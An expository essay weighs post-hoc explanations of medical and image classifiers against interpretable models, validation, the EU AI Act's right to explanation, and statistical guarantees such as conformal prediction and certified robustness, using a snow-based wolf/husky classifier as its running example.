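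Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations but accept that a heatmap marking a kidney does not show whether the model responded to the kidney's shape or to something else. They think patient records are different, because a marked feature such as a glucose level has a clear meaning and a doctor can judge whether it makes sense. That helps with the first premise, but the doctor still has to know whether the model has given that glucose level the right weight.

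### Odd reasons that work

We can't tell whether a label is right from how sensible or strange the highlighted region looks. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes COVID-19 models that predicted bad outcomes from chest X-rays partly by using the marker for a portable machine. The review calls such features erroneous but notes that the marker generally indicates a sicker patient, so it carries real information about the outcome. Counting portable X-rays could help a hospital forecast how many patients will deteriorate. But a prediction based on the marker would be of little use to a doctor who had ordered the portable X-ray because the patient looked so ill.

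In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London discussed a well-known case in which a neural network, using patient records, predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. The prediction was correct as a forecast of what happens under normal practice, although it looks absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals typically send asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowers their death rate.

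A prediction that asthma patients have a low risk of death may be accurate under current care. It would be dangerously wrong as advice about who needs intensive care, because an asthma patient sent to an ordinary ward would lose the treatment that keeps the death rate low. In both uses, a faithful explanation would be that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The explanation therefore can't show whether the prediction is valid, because that depends on the question the hospital wants to answer.

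### What the user already knows

Ribeiro and colleagues expected users to combine explanations with their own knowledge. They argued that people usually know something about the subject, and can use this knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it.

Explanations work better for rejecting a model's reasoning than for accepting its prediction. If an explanation shows that a diagnosis depended on the patient's ID number, any doctor can see that the reasoning is bad, although the diagnosis may still be right. No equally simple observation confirms a diagnosis. The sneezing and headache in the LIME paper's flu example could also come from a cold.

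In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called for rigorous validation in place of explanations for single patients. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group argues that explanations can be useful for examining a model in general but not for deciding about one patient, because users too often can't tell whether an individual explanation is sensible and rely on unsupported intuition. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* also describes Ghassemi's concern that people find AI more trustworthy when it comes with explanations, even when it is less accurate.

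The experiments with clinicians and lay people mostly support Ghassemi's view of heatmaps. They are weaker evidence against Ribeiro and colleagues' general claim, which assumes that the user understands the model's reasoning. A doctor who sees a heatmap's bright patch on an X-ray often does not yet understand that reasoning.

### Models that people can read

Rudin accepts that understanding matters, and concludes that when health or liberty is at stake, developers should build models that people can interpret from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that a separate explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

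Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people make mistakes in 1% of the entries, about 73% of completed forms contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know about the omission, which they could see at once in a transparent model. She reports that a transparent model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

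The case is strongest for data of this kind, where each feature has a meaning. Rudin acknowledges that deep networks have a large advantage on images, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. Madsen and colleagues object that such networks are often only partly interpretable, because a designer may constrain one component and leave the rest opaque.

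If people could really read a model, they could see how it uses each feature. That would settle the second premise, but they would still have to test the third. Anyone can check that the three rules apply to a particular defendant, but that doesn't show that the defendant will be arrested again. Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid involved both interpretability and testing. Different algorithms for predicting failures varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set. Interpretable results helped her team to find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The team measured the predictions and found that correcting these problems improved them significantly.

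### Trust based on a record of success

London argues that accuracy should come before explanation where causes are poorly understood, which he says includes much of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. But persuasive explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually proved the theory false.

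He would therefore treat an AI system like a drug, which regulators approve for particular conditions. Developers would test the system on several data sets that reflect different settings, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and label it with the tasks for which they had tested it. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards. The pneumonia network's label might permit forecasting deaths under normal care and warn against using the network to assign intensive care beds.

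Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this idea a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it, even if no one can follow the process. They adopt a formal statement that amounts to

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

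Four kinds of evidence can indicate reliability:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which examines whether results reflect core features of a model or are artefacts of it
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the judgement of experts

The inequality is a modest claim. It would hold if the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, and a doctor would hardly act on a melanoma diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right. To be useful for a particular decision, the account needs an error rate for patients like the one in question. Durán and Jongsma recognise that reliability depends on the setting, and give the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose reliability differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

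They are sceptical of heatmaps because a second algorithm produces them, and the user has to trust that algorithm too. A perfectly faithful explanation would remove this objection, but it would not replace evidence of reliability, so that part of their position still holds. They are less consistent about whether transparency is needed. They say that reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

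Even a justified belief in a prediction may not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm finds that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Doctors who fully accept this prediction can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected.

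The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions the demand for interpretability in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, which they may be able to get in another way. In her view, treating opacity as the problem confuses one possible solution with the problem. For example, doctors can find out whether a mole is a melanoma from a biopsy, but not from a heatmap.

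In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote also judges opacity by its consequences. He argues that an opaque model is a problem if its opacity makes it harder to ensure that the model generalises or harder for clinicians to make good decisions with it. Testing, however, may not fully address these problems.

### When the test data share the shortcut

Grote's first concern leads to the best argument for keeping explanations: a shortcut may be present in every data set the developers have.

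Suppose a network detects pneumonia only by the marker on portable X-rays. In two hospitals, 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others have portable X-rays, so the network is right for 90% of patients in both. Testing on more patients from these hospitals would only make the developers more certain of the 90%. A third hospital uses portable machines for everyone. The network diagnoses pneumonia in every patient there, so if a fifth of them have the disease, the network is right for only 20%. Conformal prediction and other statistical guarantees would not prevent this if they assumed that the third hospital's patients were like those in the first two.

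A faithful heatmap of a single X-ray could reveal the marker before the network reached the third hospital. According to the paper on the KAIZEN method, this is why DeGrave and colleagues considered external data alone insufficient and wanted evaluators to also examine what a model relies on. Madsen and colleagues make the same argument about measures of bias, which cover only attributes that someone has thought to measure. They cite a hospital whose hiring system accepted only candidates with programming experience for a job entering patient data. No standard fairness measure would include programming experience. Once someone has noticed such a bias, a metric can measure how much damage it does.

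The hospital example shows that unexpected biases exist, but there is no sign that investigators used a post-hoc explanation to find this one. In controlled tests, heatmaps have often failed to reveal shortcuts that the user did not already suspect. The argument therefore supports looking at explanations, but not assuming that a model is unbiased when they look normal. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* applies the same standard to cancer scans. If heatmaps repeatedly mark image borders or artefacts, researchers should worry that the model depends on how the scans were made. Heatmaps that mark a plausible part of the tumour provide a hypothesis for further validation.

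Cinà and colleagues argue that developers do not have to choose between validating a model and explaining it, and should validate it either way. They add that clinical trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. Explanations could save money by letting developers discard an implausible model before paying for a trial. But developers who discarded every implausible model would also lose some that predict reliably for odd reasons. It would be safer to use the explanation to design the next test. For the pneumonia network, that means collecting X-rays from a hospital where the marker has no connection with the disease.

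London's comparison with drugs is also open to dispute. Cinà and colleagues prefer to compare AI with X-ray machines, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate, because someone has to recognise when the machine goes wrong. This is a good reason for users to understand a system's typical failures, but they could learn about these from a list of failures found in testing, not only from a heatmap.

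### What Article 86 of the EU AI Act grants

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation makes about them on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

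The right in Article 86 covers most of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It would not usually apply to a network used to read X-rays, because such a network would normally be high-risk as a medical device under Annex I.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the EU AI Act and was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes amendments from July 2026 that kept this as the Act's general starting date but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in Chapter III. For systems in Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore appears to be in force as of December 2026. But the postponed rules include those that determine which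 systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before those rules apply.

Article 86 grants an explanation, which does not certify that the decision was correct. An employer could truthfully explain that a system ranked an applicant low because of a gap in her employment, even if she was the best candidate. She could then contest that reason. It is doubtful that a post-hoc explanation would even satisfy the article. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods could do so unless the provider adds information, such as a guarantee that the explanation also holds for similar applicants.

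## Methods that do give guarantees about predictions

Some methods do give guarantees, and a simple classifier that labels photos "wolf" or "husky" shows what each guarantee covers. Suppose the classifier looks only for snow, giving "wolf" a score of 0.95 if it finds any and "husky" a score of 0.95 otherwise. Half the animals in a reserve are wolves and half are huskies. In winter, 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies stand on snow, so the classifier is right 95% of the time. In summer there is no snow, so it labels every animal "husky" and is right half the time.

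### A test with an error bound

The simplest guarantee comes from counting errors on labelled photos that played no part in building the classifier. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent photos is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. If a model makes no errors on 300 photos, its error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon with no complications in 60 operations could still have a true complication rate of 5%.

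Errors raise the limit, to about 2.6% for three errors in 300 photos. The snow classifier would make about 15 errors on 300 winter photos, for a limit of about 8%. That limit is valid for winter photos from this reserve, but not for summer photos, where the error rate is 50%. It also applies only to the average error rate across winter photos. The classifier gets every husky on snow wrong, but these make up only 2.5% of the winter photos.

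*SafeRestore* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for a system that restores industrial images. The developers again have to fix everything in advance and draw independent images, so 300 frames of the same ten animals would not count as 300 cases. The public records for the *SafeRestore* data set don't identify individual wafers or production lots, so nobody can use them to check whether the images are independent.

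Choosing among several tested versions weakens the guarantee too. If each of five versions has a 10% chance of passing wrongly and the developers may use any that passes, the chance of a wrong certificate could be as high as 50%. Even a properly conducted test does not give the probability that a particular image is safe.

### Calibration

Calibration means that a classifier's scores match how often its labels are right. In winter, the snow classifier gives every label a score of 0.95 and 95% of its labels are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it labels a husky on snow "wolf" with the same score of 0.95. Calibration groups photos by score, so it can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones with the same score.

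Developers can often repair poor calibration after training. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a vehicle-recognition network whose scores were too close to 0 and 1. The repair converts each score to odds, raises the odds to a power γ and multiplies the result by a constant δ. Developers fit γ and δ to labelled data. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The correction is less reliable the more the photos in use differ from the labelled data. In summer, the snow classifier would still assign 0.95 to labels that are right half the time.

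Many hospitals and companies want to use confidence scores to decide which cases to pass to a person. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this idea on models for satellite images. Leaving out the 10% of images with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain fell to zero as the researchers degraded the images further, and it became negative for the most overconfident models.

Newer networks may cope better with distribution shift. Hekler and colleagues found that these networks' calibration error was often lower under shift than on ordinary test photos. The shift raised the networks' confidence relative to their accuracy, which partly cancelled their initial underconfidence. This does not guarantee good calibration, because it depends on two errors happening to offset each other.

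### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set includes the right label. Suppose developers have 999 labelled photos that they did not use for training, and want 90% coverage:

1. For each photo, they compute 1 minus the classifier's score for the true class. A high result means that the classifier did badly.
2. They sort the 999 results and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
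3. For a new photo, they include every class for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.85, the prediction set contains every class that scores at least 0.15. A husky photo that scores 0.88 for "wolf" and 0.12 for "husky" would get the set {wolf}, which leaves out the correct class. With a threshold of 0.90 it would get {wolf, husky}, which includes the correct class but doesn't help the user decide between the two.

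The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new photo comes from the same source as the other 999, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. In that case, the set includes the right label. The argument works for any classifier, however bad, and requires only exchangeability, meaning the 1,000 photos would be just as likely in any other order.

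The 90% is an average over new photos and over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 999 photos, the true coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%. Coverage can also differ greatly between groups. For the snow classifier in winter, about 95% of the calibration results are 0.05 and the rest are 0.95, so the threshold is 0.05 and every prediction set contains one label. Overall coverage is 95%, above the target, but coverage for huskies on snow is zero. In summer every prediction set is {husky}, and overall coverage falls to 50%.

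Experiments on real networks show similar failures. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applied the standard procedure to ImageNet photos with added noise. Coverage was 0.87 at the mildest noise level and 0.50 at the strongest. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) changed only how common each class was, and this broke the guarantee. A hospital that knows how common each disease will be can reweight its calibration images to match.

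Other methods for handling distribution shift require some knowledge of the shift. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive a lower bound on coverage from the classifier's loss on the original data and the size of the shift. In experiments, their method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that an earlier method requires the possible kinds of shift to be specified in advance and often produces much larger sets than necessary. When the only classes are wolf and husky, any set with more than one label contains both.

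### Certified robustness

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change to the photo smaller than a given distance can alter the label. One way to get one is to limit how fast the network's output can change as the photo changes. If the raw score for "wolf" exceeds the one for "husky" by m, and this lead can change by at most K per unit of distance, then no change smaller than m/K can turn the label from "wolf" to "husky".

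Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks of this kind with up to 2 billion parameters. Their best network for small changes classified 57.0% of ImageNet photos correctly, and 41.2% both correctly and with a certificate for a distance of 0.14. A separate network, trained for a distance of 1, reached 41.0% and 22.4%. The larger networks did better, so these figures may well keep rising, but getting certificates still means giving up a lot of accuracy.

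The distances are also very small. In a 224 × 224 colour photo with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 allows every value to change by only 0.0026, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Replacing snow with grass over a third of the photo, and changing each value there by 0.3, is a distance of about 67.

Randomized smoothing works with ordinary networks. It classifies many noisy copies of a photo and returns the most common label. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, gives the certified distance as

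r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is again the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ the inverse normal distribution function, p₁ a cautious low estimate of the winning class's average score and p₂ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the distance is 0.64. These certificates have a small chance of being wrong, because they depend on random samples. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies per photo and accepted a risk of 0.1%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification almost ten times faster.

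Other certificates cover large changes to a small area, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one will cover any sticker up to a certain size. The method covers a clean photo with each pair of masks in turn. If the classifier gives the right label every time, no such sticker can change the system's final answer.

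The snow classifier could do very well by this standard. Snow fills so much of a winter photo that two masks would rarely hide all of it, so the label would stay "wolf". That label would be correct for a photo of a wolf, but for a husky the same calculation would prove only that the classifier keeps giving the wrong label.

### Pixels that are provably sufficient

Formal explanations apply similar proofs to parts of the image. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) look for a set of pixels sufficient to fix the label. As long as these pixels keep their values, no allowed change to the others can alter the label. The set is minimal if removing any pixel would break the guarantee. A photo can have several minimal sets. For example, if either the snow or the trees are enough to guarantee the label "wolf", the snow pixels form one set and the tree pixels another.

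To find such a set, a program frees pixels one at a time, each time using a verifier, which proves properties of networks, to check whether the label can now change. It can't test each pixel separately and then free all those that passed, because changing two pixels together may change the label even if changing either one alone doesn't.

The meaning of "sufficient" depends on which changes to the other inputs are allowed. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets them take any value in their full range. A set of snow pixels that was sufficient in this sense would prove that the classifier predicts "wolf" whatever animal stands in front of the snow, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut than any heatmap could give. But most work on image networks allows only tiny changes, and a proof that the label stays the same when the husky's fur changes by 1% reveals very little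 about what the classifier would predict if the husky were a wolf.

Proofs of this kind also require a lot of computation. For a small network on 32 × 32 photos, Boumazouza and colleagues found that exact methods ran out of time or memory. Their approximate method took about 32 minutes per photo in one configuration. With allowed changes of less than 1%, it freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, which left more than half the photo in the explanation. The full version, which adds a refinement step, freed 241 on average.

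De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested a network with about 230,000 units on three photos of the same size. A standard explanation took more than seven hours per photo and contained 731 pixels on average. The verifier ran out of time on every one of these pixels, so it never showed that any was necessary. Explanations under a new definition, which lists undecided pixels separately, took under two hours. They were similar in size, but this time the verifier found a label change for 467 of the pixels. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that much of the field works only with simpler models, such as decision trees, because of the computation involved.

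Narrower questions can take less computation to answer. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) ask only whether a model could mistake a "stop" sign for one particular dangerous alternative, such as "60 kph". They prove that small changes to the pixels most sensitive to that mistake can't cause it. The proof doesn't rule out the same mistake after changes to other pixels.

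Verifiers can also check attributions. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) calculated exact Shapley values for an image of a handwritten digit divided into an 8 × 8 grid. The grid has more than 10¹⁹ on/off combinations, but the calculation took 34 seconds because the network's output was constant over large groups of them. The method could not find tight bounds on three tabular data sets with fewer than 60 features. Exact Shapley values remove the sampling error from a heatmap, but they still depend on the value that replaces the squares turned off, which was black here.

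### Stability guarantees for attributions

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) offers a weaker guarantee, which makes its method practical for large networks. The method gives a classifier only the image patches that an explanation marks as important, then checks whether the label stays the same when a few more are revealed. In one example, the patches that LIME marked were enough for the classifier to output "loggerhead sea turtle", but adding three more changed the label to "coral reef".

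The stability rate is the share of such additions, up to r patches, that leave the label unchanged. To estimate it within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, they need

N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. With ε and δ both 0.1, that is 150 runs of the classifier, whatever its size. On photographs, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient methods, and all did better than randomly chosen patches.

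Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate of "hard" stability, which originally meant that no addition changes the label. Their version requires only 22 runs at the same settings if all of them agree. However, it guarantees only that a random addition has at most a 10% chance of changing the label, so a few additions may still change it. A perfectly stable explanation for the husky on snow might consist of snow patches that keep the label at "wolf".

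### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | Model or world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Error rate below a limit, with stated confidence | Independent photos from the population of use | World |
| Calibration | Scores match the share of right labels, on average | Photos in use resemble those used to check the scores | World |
| Conformal prediction | Set includes the right label at a stated average rate | Exchangeable photos | World |
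| Certified robustness | Label stays the same within a set distance | The change is of the stated kind and size | Model |
| Formal explanation | Chosen pixels fix the label | The other pixels stay within a stated range | Model |
| Stability certificate | Revealing more patches rarely changes the label | Random additions and a fixed way of hiding patches | Model |

Methods that give guarantees about whether predictions are correct all need true labels, and their guarantees depend on the population the data come from. Proofs about the model's behavior hold even if the population changes, but they don't show that its predictions are correct, since they would hold equally well for a classifier that was always wrong.

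### From a suspicious heatmap to a bound

A heatmap can still help developers decide which labelled photos to collect. Suppose LIME marks the snow in several photos, and the developers suspect that the classifier uses snow to tell wolves from huskies. They divide the animals into four groups: wolves on snow, wolves without snow, huskies on snow and huskies without snow. They freeze the classifier and collect new photos for each group from the places where they plan to use it. They leave out the photos that raised the suspicion, because they chose those after seeing how the classifier behaved.

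To say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% in a single group, they would need 300 photos without an error. For four groups, they have to divide the 5% risk of a wrong statement among the groups, so they need about 440 photos per group, or roughly 1,750 in all. If the classifier makes no errors on these photos, they can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1% in every group.

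This bound holds for any mixture of the four groups, whereas an ordinary test on winter photos gives no such guarantee. If the reserve lost all its snow, or every husky moved onto it, the overall error rate would still be below 1%, provided that the photos within each group stayed similar.

The snow classifier would fail the test almost immediately, since it mislabels every husky on snow. A less extreme classifier might mislabel 24 of 60 such photos. The developers could conclude, with 95% confidence, that its error rate for this group is at least 29%. Measurements on edited photos could show how much the snow contributes to these errors, but the error rate comes from real photos. If the developers retrain the classifier to fix the problem, they need new photos for the next test.

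If the heatmap marked the snow by mistake, the developers have only wasted the effort of collecting the photos. If it missed a shortcut, such as a red collar, the bound for each group could hold even if the error rate is high among huskies with red collars.
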